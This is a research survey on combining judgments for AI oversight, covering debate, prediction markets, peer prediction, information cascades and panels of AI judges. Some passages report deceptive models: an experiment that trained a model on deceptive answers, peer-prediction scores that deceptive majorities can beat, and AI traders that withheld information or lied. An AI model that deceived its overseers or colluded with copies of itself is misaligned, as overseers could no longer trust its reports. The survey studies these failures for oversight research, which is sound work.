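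Debaters face the same incentive as these traders, since they win by getting the judge's vote. If a false argument is the surest way to get it, training will tend to produce false arguments. But debate also gives at least one participant a reason to correct the judge. The engineer profits by betting on the panel's misreading, and the panel never hears about it, whereas a debater on the other side of the question can win only by explaining the chart. Debate loses this advantage if the judge can't follow the correction.

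A market could copy this feature by letting traders address the panel. If the price were 0.855, the engineer could move it to 0.1, explain the chart, and make $183 if the panel then rejected the claim. Hubinger's market making similarly rewards an adversary for arguments that change the predicted verdict.

Polymarket settles disputes with something like a panel. As Kota describes the process, somebody posts a deposit and proposes an outcome, which stands if nobody objects within a set period. If somebody does object, as happens with about 1.5% of proposals, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those who vote incorrectly lose money. No higher authority decides which vote was correct, so in practice a voter has to guess what most other voters will choose, much as in Keynes's contest.

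### Paying for agreement

The last option compares the participants' reports with each other, without any outside check. The simplest version pays people for giving the same answer, which can reward them for withholding what they know. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx", because others probably won't know the species. Likewise, the engineer who knows that the test rig drifts would do best to approve the report along with everyone else.

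**Peer prediction** rewards a report for how well it predicts another person's report. Suppose half of all alloy claims are true and each reviewer's private impression is right two times in three. A reviewer with a good impression should think there is a 5/9 chance that a second reviewer also has one (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). A reviewer with a bad impression should think the chance is 4/9. The manufacturer asks the reviewer only for "good" or "bad" and works out the matching forecast of the second reviewer's answer. It then pays $100 plus $100 times the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second reviewer's actual answer.

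If the second reviewer is honest, an honest report earns $31.30 on average and a false one earns $28.80, so honesty is an equilibrium. Always saying "good" is also an equilibrium, and it pays everyone more, at $41.20 each, but the manufacturer learns nothing from the reports.

Lehmann reports an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They soon settled into an equilibrium of untruthful answers that paid more, while a comparison group on fixed pay was more honest. The game made this easy because it displayed the possible earnings and honest answers took no effort. When good answers take work, payment may matter more. In an experiment by Baillon and colleagues, people who bet on others' answers did more unpaid work to gather evidence than people without an incentive, though less than people who bet on the truth.

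**Self-resolving markets** apply the idea to prices. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier prices, and set a new one. After each trade the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last price stands in for the truth. A trader who moved the price from *q*₀ to *q* in a market that closes at *r* receives

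b[*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1−*r*) ln((1−*q*)/(1−*q*₀))].

This is the LMSR payment averaged over the two answers, with *r* as the probability of "yes". With b = 100 and a closing price of 0.8, a trader who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns $19, and one who moved it from 0.5 to 0.9 earns $15.

The closing price can be used in place of the true answer because the last trader has seen everyone else's trades and has some private information. Traders could still try to mislead whoever comes last, since this formula pays more when the final price is extreme. The design therefore scores only traders followed by at least *k* others, so that later information outweighs any one trader's influence. The last *k* traders receive a flat fee.

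Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest trading is then an equilibrium, provided that traders start from the same beliefs, update them rationally, and care only about average profit. Their signals must also be independent once the truth is fixed, and each signal must carry at least a minimum amount of information. For reviewers who are right two times in three, the formula in the proof gives *k* = 6. Only three people on a panel of nine would then have a reason to be careful, and scoring nine people would take a panel of about fifteen.

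Uninformative equilibria remain, such as every trader repeating the opening price. Nobody earns anything that way, so it pays less than honesty. Traders who can conspire could do better by agreeing to move the price to 0.99 and keep it there, which earns the first of them about $64 to share with the others. They could also all swap "yes" and "no", which pays exactly as much as honesty if the market opens at 0.5.

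Honest mistakes may be a bigger threat than conspiracy. If the reviewers have all misread the same chart, their signals aren't independent, and the market's closing price reflects the misreading. An engineer who correctly trades against it makes money only if later traders treat the price change as evidence. Otherwise they push the price back, and the engineer loses money despite being right.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tried peer prediction on language models. A small scoring model estimates the probability of one model's answer, then re-estimates it after reading a second model's answer. The second model's reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The scoring model does not have to judge whether either answer is correct.

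Researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even when the model producing the scores had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

Larger peer-prediction scorers did worse in some tests. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with the correctness of individual answers, the best scorer had half a billion parameters and a correlation of 0.19. With 7 billion parameters the correlation was −0.16, while direct grading by a model of that size reached 0.24. A sponsor with a reasonably capable judge may therefore do better to have it grade answers directly. Across topics, peer scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics and hardly at all in the humanities.

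The method is also vulnerable when many of the models deceive. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller scorer, the honest models still scored higher at an even split, but results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. A group of copies of one model looks especially risky, because whatever leads one copy to deceive would probably lead the others to do the same, even if they don't conspire.

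## Dispersed information and how much of it gets pooled

In most of the examples so far, each turbine reviewer has an imperfect opinion of the whole claim. But information can also be dispersed, meaning that several people each hold a piece of the evidence and no single piece settles the question.

Suppose the 20,000-hour figure is an extrapolation from short tests, and three reviewers each know one relevant fact. The engineer knows that the thermometer on the test rig read 30 degrees too high, so the blades ran cooler than the report states. The metallurgist knows that the alloy's life halves with every 15-degree rise in temperature. The statistician knows that the raw data imply a life of 60,000 hours at the temperature the blades actually reached. The operating temperature is 30 degrees higher than in the tests, so the life halves twice, to 15,000 hours, and the claim is false.

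If any one of these facts had been different, the claim would have been true. The life would be 60,000 hours if the thermometer were accurate, 30,000 if life halved only every 30 degrees, and 25,000 if the raw data implied 100,000 hours. If each fact is independently as likely to be good as bad, the claim is false in one combination out of eight. A reviewer who knows only one of the bad facts therefore estimates a 25% chance that the claim is false. All three reviewers vote to approve, and their estimates average to a 75% chance that the claim is true, although their combined knowledge proves it false.

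Averaging helps when reviewers make separate, noisy estimates of the same thing. Here nobody has made an error, so a hundred more reviewers who each knew one of these facts would leave the average at 75%.

### What a vote throws away

*Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with pooling the evidence itself, using a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. One source of information is at least as informative as another if a rational person using it can do at least as well in every possible decision. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when the second source is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone with only the first source could produce the second by dropping details or adding random noise.

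Votes are a garbling of the evidence behind them. Anyone who knew all three facts about the blades could predict each reviewer's vote, but nobody could recover the facts from three approvals. Zhang and colleagues show the same for multi-agent debate. The argument also covers the verdict in a structured debate, if "the evidence" includes everything the debaters and the judge know.

This sets an upper limit on how well any procedure can do, but it doesn't show how far below that limit a given procedure falls. It also assumes someone who can work out everything the evidence implies, which the turbine reviewers can't do with 300 pages. A weak judge might decide better after hearing three well-chosen facts than after receiving the whole file.

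Training data can't be pooled directly from language models, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the pooled evidence by multiplying the models' probabilities for each answer. With five small models, this was the most accurate method on all six question sets tested. It got 73.7% of formal logic questions right, compared with 61.9% for a majority vote. But its lead over the best alternative on each set was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

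The multiplication is exact only if the models' private information is independent once the right answer is fixed, which is not the case in the blade puzzle. The tested version also assumes that all answers are equally likely at the start. In the puzzle, it would give the false claim a 96% chance of being true, which is worse than averaging. Correcting for the true starting odds lowers this to 36%, which correctly makes the claim more likely false than true, but the three facts together would show with certainty that it is false.

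### Groups talk about what everyone knows

The three reviewers could solve the puzzle by talking if each mentioned the right fact. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether groups do this. Students met in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each.

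When every member read everything, groups chose candidate A 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. In another condition, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of B's, and only one of B's four bad points, though the members together had the complete descriptions. These groups tended to pick whichever candidate most members had preferred beforehand, and what members remembered afterwards suggested that the discussion had reinforced their one-sided picture. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone shares favor the wrong option and people can identify the right one only by combining what they know separately.

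Part of the explanation is that more people can mention a widely known fact. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Stasser and Titus add that people mostly bring up facts that favor the option they already prefer, which here is the wrong one.

Later work supports this account. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, and structured discussion increased sharing. But groups shared less when their members knew different things, which is when they had most to gain from sharing. In an experiment with three-person groups, *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that members spent more time discussing facts they all already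 knew, but only the amount of discussion of facts they didn't all know affected the quality of their decision.

Groups of AI models also have trouble pooling dispersed information. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested 15 models on them. Groups of agents that each held part of the information were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all of it were right 80.7% of the time. The researchers generated most of the tasks automatically and kept those that GPT-4.1 failed with partial information and solved with full information. This selection guarantees that GPT-4.1 scores low before discussion, but it doesn't guarantee a low score afterward.

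The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time in ordinary discussion and 92.6% of the time when the researchers put everything each agent knew into its first message. Accuracy rose to 80% under a lighter rule that required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. In a separate test on three tasks, agents who were merely asked to share everything were right 46.7% of the time.

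In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a separate program chose which agent should speak next and whether to ask for new evidence, a clarification or a challenge. Across 12 models, the program's best version averaged 83% on the same collection of tasks, against 26% for agents that took turns. Performance fell most when the program could no longer call on agents who had said little.

For 11 of the 12 models, the best version of steered discussion did better than giving every agent all the evidence. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which applies to perfect reasoners. The agents with full information voted without discussion, so some of the difference may come from the extra rounds of reasoning that discussion provided.

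### What a debater might dig up

In a structured debate, wanting to win also gives the challenger a reason to look for facts that nobody has mentioned. A fact like the faulty thermometer helps its case more than anything in the executive summary.

A debate can use only the facts its debaters can reach, though. If the fault appears in the calibration log, a debater with access to the log may find it. If only the engineer knows about it, the debater would have to question the engineer, which the usual rules don't provide for. The defender has a strong incentive not to mention the thermometer. The challenger also needs all three facts, because any one of them alone leaves the claim looking likely.

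Experiments in which people had to argue for a side are somewhat encouraging. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups using an advocacy procedure brought up more shared and more unshared information than groups in free discussion. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups without one, but they also had more personal conflict. According to the study, the benefit may shrink when the shared facts more strongly favor the wrong choice.

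With AI agents, the results depended on the model. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to dissent, accuracy rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dissenters were not rewarded for changing anyone's mind. Training debaters to win would reward them for finding facts that influence the judge. This might work better than telling an agent to disagree, but it would also reward debaters for using misleading facts.

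### When a price can pool everything

In a market, the three reviewers might not need to talk. Suppose they bet on the blades falling short, and each moves the price to their honest estimate. The engineer moves it to 0.25, from which the others infer that the thermometer was wrong. The metallurgist combines this with the fact about heat and moves the price to 0.5. The statistician now knows all three facts and moves it to 1. This works only if the traders know what every possible price would mean, including the prices they don't see.

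A theorem by Michael Ostrovsky (2012), which Galanis uses as a benchmark, gives conditions under which this should succeed. It applies to markets such as the LMSR and requires the claim to be separable. A claim is not separable if the price can get stuck at a level that matches every trader's private estimate, even though their combined information would show that it is wrong. If the claim is separable, rational traders who can keep trading indefinitely will eventually bring the price to the truth in every equilibrium, whatever the opening price. They may still bluff or delay, as traders with complementary information sometimes have reason to do, but as long as the price is uninformative, at least one of them can expect to profit from moving it.

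Some simple claims fail this condition. Suppose two castings fit together if and only if they come from the same batch, and each is equally likely to come from either of two batches. One reviewer knows which batch the first casting came from, and another knows which batch the second came from. Each reviewer sees a 50% chance of a fit, whichever batch their casting came from. At a price of 50 cents neither has a reason to trade, so the price can stay there forever, even though they could settle the question by telling each other what they know.

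The sponsor could fix this by opening a separate market for each combination of batches, because a claim that pays in only one combination of facts is always separable. The claim that the turbine blades will fall short is one example. But the sponsor would have to know in advance which facts matter, and the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no fact, so twenty such facts would need more than a million markets.

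Prices in laboratory markets with human traders also reflect public information better than private information, even though traders can profit from what others don't know. In one of the earliest studies, Plott and Sunder (1988) found that prices pooled private information in some designs, such as those with a separate claim for each possible outcome, but not in others. Page and Siemroth (2021) later analysed 664 experimental markets from five studies and, as Galanis reports, found that prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

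### AI traders with private signals

Galanis tested AI traders only on separable claims, so according to the theorem they should succeed every time. Three agents took turns trading on whether a company's profits would pass a target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in one country had exceeded a million. Each agent knew one signal in the first three set-ups and two in the very hard one.

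The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and twelve teams drawn from eight models. A second experiment in April used 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, the average belief is what the agents' private signals would justify before any trading. The median price covers all first-wave teams, and the last two columns give the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the truth.

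| Set-up | Claim pays if | Actual signals | Average belief in right answer | Median price of right answer | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75 | Almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.83 | Almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25 | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
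| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

In the hard set-up, which has the same structure as the blade puzzle, the typical market did far better than an average of the agents' private beliefs. Some of that was probably luck, because prices in markets with the weakest models drifted to about 0.75 for "yes" in both the hard and the very hard set-ups, although "yes" was right in only one of them. Prices in markets with the most capable January models tended to stay near 0.5 in both.

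The very hard set-up is difficult because the third agent has to draw an inference from the second agent leaving the price unchanged. The first agent sees two yes signals, can't tell whether there are two or three in all, and sets the price at 0.5. The others can tell that the first agent did not see two no signals, because it would then have set the price to 0. The second agent also sees two yes signals and leaves the price at 0.5. If the signal the third agent can't see had been a no, the second agent would have seen it, worked out that exactly two signals were yes, and moved the price to 1. The third agent should therefore conclude that all three are yes and move the price to 0.

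This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but nothing in their comments during trading suggested that any had recognised it. Galanis compares the result with experiments on people, who rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

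Letting the agents post public comments did not make prices more accurate, and the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small average effect. Longer trading, instructions to plan ahead and a summary of earlier results didn't help either. The agents were trading against each other, so they had a reason to withhold information. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, and an AI judge found more withholding and lying in the harder set-ups. This complicates Sunstein's argument that betting draws out private knowledge, because traders who can profit by betting on what they know also have a reason not to explain it while they can still trade.

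The April models made fewer serious mistakes, but in the very hard set-up they were no better at finding the answer. In that set-up, 10% of their markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer, compared with 30% for all the January teams, and 66% ended within 0.1 of 0.5, compared with 38%. This would be an improvement for the turbine manufacturer, because a price close to the wrong answer could lead it to make bad blades, while a price near 0.5 would give it a reason to keep investigating. However, the manufacturer couldn't tell from a price near 0.5 whether the evidence was missing or the traders had failed to combine it.

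## Cascades and conformity

The AI traders in the hardest of those markets learned too little from one another's moves. People can have the opposite problem in a cascade, where they rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Suppose the nine turbine reviewers announce their verdicts one at a time, and the first two approve the report. The third has doubts but reasons that two competent colleagues probably had grounds for approving, so approves too. The fourth hears three approvals and can't tell that the third added no information.

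A cascade can happen even if nobody wants to fit in. Under conformity, the third reviewer still thinks the report is flawed but approves it because contradicting the metallurgist would be awkward. Nine people can also approve a bad report without influencing each other, if they have all misread the same chart. Devenow and Welch (1996) make this point about investors, many of whom may buy the same "hot" stocks simply because they all received the same news.

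These problems have different remedies. A secret ballot prevents cascades and conformity but does nothing about the chart. If reviewers have to announce their evidence along with their verdicts, the fourth reviewer learns of the third's doubts, which stops a cascade, but a reviewer who is afraid of the metallurgist may still keep quiet.

### How two approvals can decide for nine

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often cascades start and how often they are wrong. In their basic model, people decide in a fixed order whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal and sees all the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. As in the jury theorem, the signals are independent conditional on whether the thing is good or bad.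 Anyone indifferent between adopting and rejecting tosses a coin.

Let each reviewer's impression be right two times in three, and suppose the claim about the blades is true. The first reviewer follows their own impression. If the second reviewer's impression agrees with the first reviewer's choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second reviewer tosses a coin. The possible results are:

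- both approve: 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9
- both reject: 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9
- they disagree: 2/9

If the claim is false, the first two figures are swapped. Two approvals therefore put the odds at 5 to 2 that the claim is true. A bad impression by the third reviewer halves the odds to 5 to 4, which still favor approval. So the third reviewer approves either way, and so does everybody after them. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first.

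The chance that the group ends up in a wrong cascade is 2/9 divided by 7/9, which is 2/7, or about 29%. One reviewer working alone is wrong 33% of the time, and a majority of nine who vote independently is wrong 14.5% of the time, so announcing verdicts in turn loses most of the benefit of having nine reviewers. The third reviewer is already in a cascade in 78% of cases, and the fifth in 95%.

More accurate reviewers help less than one might hope. If each is right 80% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade is still 1/7, while a majority vote of nine independent reviewers would be wrong only 2% of the time. The chance of a wrong cascade also depends on how reviewers break ties. At two-thirds accuracy, it falls from 2/7 to 1/5 if reviewers who are evenly torn follow their own impression instead of tossing a coin.

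Someone who sees only the final tally could badly misread it. Nine approvals would give odds of 512 to 1 that the claim is true if the reviewers were independent, but only 5 to 2 if they announced their approvals in turn, because the last seven would then add no information.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider what happens when people differ slightly in accuracy. Suppose the metallurgist goes first and is right 70% of the time, while the others are still right two times in three. The metallurgist's choice now outweighs any contrary impression the second reviewer has, so there is no tie to break. Everyone copies the metallurgist, and the panel of nine is right only 70% of the time. This is a reason to have the most respected reviewer speak last.

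Cascades are also fragile, which helps distinguish them from conformity. When people follow a majority because they fear punishment, a longer run makes the majority harder to defy, but a long cascade rests on no more evidence than a short one. Suppose the manufacturer publishes one bad test result after eight approvals, and the result is no more reliable than a single reviewer's impression. The odds fall to 5 to 4. A ninth reviewer with a bad impression now puts them at 5 to 8 and rejects the report, so reviewers' decisions again depend on their own impressions.

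If people could see earlier signals as well as earlier choices, they would eventually stop repeating a wrong choice, because each new signal would add to the shared evidence. AI reviewers are vulnerable to the same error when they see previous reviewers' verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Passing on the evidence would help if the next reviewer can understand it.

### Cascades in the laboratory

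*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the idea with two urns. Two thirds of the balls in each urn were of that urn's type, so one ball was about as informative as a turbine reviewer's impression. The experimenters secretly chose an urn. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from it, then publicly guessed which urn it was, and earned money for a correct guess. When the first guesses matched, later participants did best to follow them whatever ball they had seen. Rational cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

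The participants may have been counting earlier guesses instead of working out the probabilities. When the urns were unequal, counting sometimes favored the wrong urn, and in those situations participants' error rate rose to as much as 50%. A person who only counts would give the seventh approval in a cascade as much weight as the first.

Cascades are also hard to identify from choices alone. A person is in a cascade only if they would have made the same choice whatever their own signal had been, but someone who agrees with the group may have received a signal that supports the same choice. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices.

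### Why a moving price breaks the chain

In the cascade model, the cost of adopting stays the same however many people have adopted, whereas a market price rises as people buy. Suppose the first two reviewers have good impressions and trade on them in an LMSR market, raising the price of "yes" to 0.80. A third reviewer with a bad impression would put the probability at 0.67 and sell, while one with a good impression would put it at 0.89 and buy. Others can therefore infer the reviewer's impression from the trade. If the price had stayed at 0.50, the reviewer would have bought with either impression, and the others could not have inferred which it was.

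*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that price changes prevent traders from herding (following the trend in past trades) as long as their private information concerns only how an event affects the asset's value.

Herding returns when people are also unsure whether any event has happened. Suppose some traders know that the manufacturer has retested the rig, but others don't. A run of purchases is stronger evidence of good results to those traders than to everyone else. They may then think the price has risen too little and buy even if their own impression of the results is bad. Even so, the price need not be badly wrong, because trades made during herding move it less.

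If traders are also unsure how good the others' information is, herding can push the price far from the true value for a while, because a run of trades by people who know little can look like one by experts. A market among strong and weak AI models might well have this problem if the models can't distinguish which of the others are reliable.

Experiments mostly support the prediction that a flexible price prevents herding. In *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, Cipriani and Guarino (2005) had participants trade in sequence at a price that adjusted to earlier trades. They rarely herded, but some ignored their private information by declining to trade. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005) ran an internet experiment with more than 6,000 people and also found that a flexible price prevented herding. However, some participants traded against the trend when their own information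 didn't justify it, which distorted prices. A flexible price therefore removes one reason for ignoring private evidence, but traders seem to have other reasons.

### Groups that see numbers and groups that talk

In a discussion, unlike in the cascade model, people can give reasons and change their minds. Whether this makes a group more accurate seems to depend on what its members exchange and how their answers are then combined.

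In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate factual quantities several times. Some saw other participants' estimates between rounds but did not discuss them. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2022) found that social influence on yes-or-no choices tends to enlarge the initial majority, which makes a group more accurate if that majority is right and less accurate otherwise. When people exchanged numerical estimates before voting, the vote could become less accurate even while the average estimate improved.

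Discussion that enlarges the majority among the turbine reviewers can also hide information. If it turned every five-to-four split into a unanimous verdict for the same side, the panel would be right as often as before, but the manufacturer could no longer distinguish a close call, with odds of 2 to 1, from real agreement. If the vote share also served as a training reward, a report that initially persuaded only five of the nine reviewers would earn 1 instead of 0.56.

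Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) reported a much more favorable result in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*. More than 5,000 people at a live event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, discussed each question for a minute and tried to agree on a number. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

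These results are compatible. Lorenz and colleagues' participants saw numbers without reasons, so they could move toward each other but couldn't find out who had a good method. In the study by Navajas and colleagues, somebody could explain how to estimate a tower's height from the number of floors. The groups also didn't talk to each other, so one group's mistake couldn't spread to the others, and averaging could reduce its effect. A numerical estimate can also move slightly toward a better answer, while a yes-or-no vote can only change completely or stay the same. The turbine manufacturer could copy this design by splitting its nine reviewers into three separate groups and averaging the groups' estimates of the blades' life in hours. That might reduce scattered errors, but it wouldn't correct an error that came from all nine misreading the same chart.

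### The martingale argument

*Debate or Vote* offers a mathematical explanation for why multi-agent debate adds so little to a majority vote. It represents each model's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. In each round, the model answers at random, with probabilities that are on average proportional to its weights. It then reads the group's answers and adds one to each answer's weight for every model that gave that answer.

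Suppose each of five models starts with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, so that it answers correctly with probability 2/3. On average, 3⅓ of the five answers will be right. After each model adds all five answers to its weights, the right answer has an average weight of 5⅓ out of 8, which is 2/3 again. Each model's belief in the right answer rises to 6/8 if four answers are right and falls to 4/8 if two are, but its average over all possible rounds stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The result requires each model's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the models it reads, which holds for identical models that all read each other.

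A majority vote on the first answers would be right 79% of the time in this example, well above 67%. If the models read each other's answers and revised their own before voting, the majority would be right about 76% of the time. Reading the other answers doesn't make the average model less accurate, but it makes the votes less independent, because the revised answers all depend on the same first round. As in a cascade, a few early answers can by chance have a lasting effect.

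The theorem assumes that models respond only to how many others gave each answer. A model that recognised a good proof would move toward the truth more often than away from it, and the result would no longer hold. The theorem describes what happens when arguments have no effect, so it can't establish that they are useless. Experiments have to determine how close real models come to ignoring arguments.

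In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five models stayed roughly flat from round to round. With the small Qwen model, the majority vote was right 77% of the time without conversation, 73.8% after two rounds in which every model read all the others' responses, and 70.5% after five such rounds. The worst case was arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 99% to 67% after five rounds. Conversation did slightly better than voting alone on some other tests, including medical questions, and giving the models different professional roles improved the medical results further.

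The researchers then changed the process to favor correct answers. In one version, any model that gave a right answer kept it for all later rounds. This raised average accuracy to about 83%, but it requires knowing the right answers. Two other versions do not. One let models keep an answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and the other had them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary conversation, but their average accuracy of about 76% was still no better than that of a simple vote.

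Work by Bertalanič and Fortuna supports the same conclusion, according to the summary in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026). They studied teams of identical models that exchanged answers without guidance. Models that started with the right answer switched to a different one, and the final consensus was sometimes wrong even though a member had already produced the right answer. Having each model check its own work alone was more cost-effective in the settings they tested.

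Another way to protect right answers is to require evidence before anyone changes them. Ali had one model review another's choice among seven policies. When the reviewer's recommendation always took effect, both reviewer models tested turned 85 of 96 correct choices into worse ones. Ali then allowed a change only if the reviewer could document, in a form a program could check, that the original choice broke a fixed constraint and the replacement didn't. This rule preserved every correct choice, but it also blocked changes to choices that broke no constraint and could have been better. On a second set of tasks, it lowered the success rate on such choices by 51 percentage points for one model and 88 for the other. Such rules suit errors that a program can recognise, such as a blade temperature outside the permitted range, better than errors of judgment.

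### Voting or talking after a structured debate

Carro and colleagues compared these ways of combining judges after a structured debate, using 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 by AI models. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and black hole images. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had three short turns each. In one debate, they disagreed about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded exploratory research.

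Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, as about 21% switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4% switched the other way. In consultancy, the switches nearly cancelled out (20% and 22.5%), yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The people who saw a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left them more room to improve.

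To study voting, the researchers later formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. A majority vote of their answers was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by stated confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Both gains were statistically significant.

These were the highest figures for any human protocol in the study, but most of the gain seems to come from the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, about 59% of individual answers were already right after the debate, so majority voting added perhaps four percentage points. Weighting votes by confidence got two more groups right out of 72. There is some independent evidence that more confident people were more accurate, though. Among people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of everyone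 in the same sample, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. In the human groups, 4.7% of participants switched to the right answer during discussion and 5.5% to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The researchers modelled these groups partly on those of Navajas and colleagues, but participants here chose between two statements instead of estimating a number, and the researchers did not average results across groups. In a further experiment, one person discussed the statements with two AI models, each arguing for a different one. The human participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

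AI judges benefited less consistently from the debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B had a statistically significant drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In each panel of AI judges, the researchers told some to start from a true view of the general topic and others from a false one. One side always had one more judge than the other, and the false side was larger in half the panels. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a majority vote after the debate was right 53.8% of the time and a confidence-weighted vote 55.3%. Judges who talked without having to agree were right 50.0% of the time. When they had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% before the discussion to 44.0% after it, significantly below the other three methods.

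That last drop may overstate how much harm persuasion did. The researchers counted panels that never agreed as wrong, and these made up 4.1% of the total (about 16 panels). Discussion turned five panels from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, but as many as two thirds of those 24 may have failed to agree. A deadlock still harms a manufacturer that needs a decision, but less than a confident wrong verdict does.

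Judges in the minority tended to yield. In panels of three copies, 25% of those in the minority after the debate changed their answer during an open discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of the minority and 5% of the majority changed their answer. The table covers discussions where the judges didn't have to agree, and compares panels of copies with diverse panels, which mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

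| Panel | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 50.5% | 50.0% | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 50.9% | 48.1% | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 59.5% | 63.1% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 58.3% | 64.3% | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of copies of the same model, minority judges who were right yielded more often than those who were wrong, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions could be more persuasive in such panels, which would be a problem for debate because it relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Another possible explanation is that judges told to hold a false view followed that instruction more rigidly.

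The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Both the gain from discussion and the reversal in who yielded were significant with seven judges but not with three. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between panels of three and seven judges under any method.

The design probably makes yielding look worse than it would be in practice. Because the researchers planted a false majority in half the panels, a judge learned almost nothing about the truth from being outnumbered. On an ordinary panel whose members are usually right, the majority is usually right too, so a dissenter who yields will often be correcting a mistake. The instructions also asked judges both to keep to their assigned view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some changes may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

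The human results have other limits. The researchers wrote the statements, and no domain experts checked them. The questions required specialised facts but little reasoning, so they resemble a single line of the turbine report more than its whole argument. The debaters also had to defend fixed statements, whereas a trained debater could search for the false claim that a particular panel was most likely to accept.

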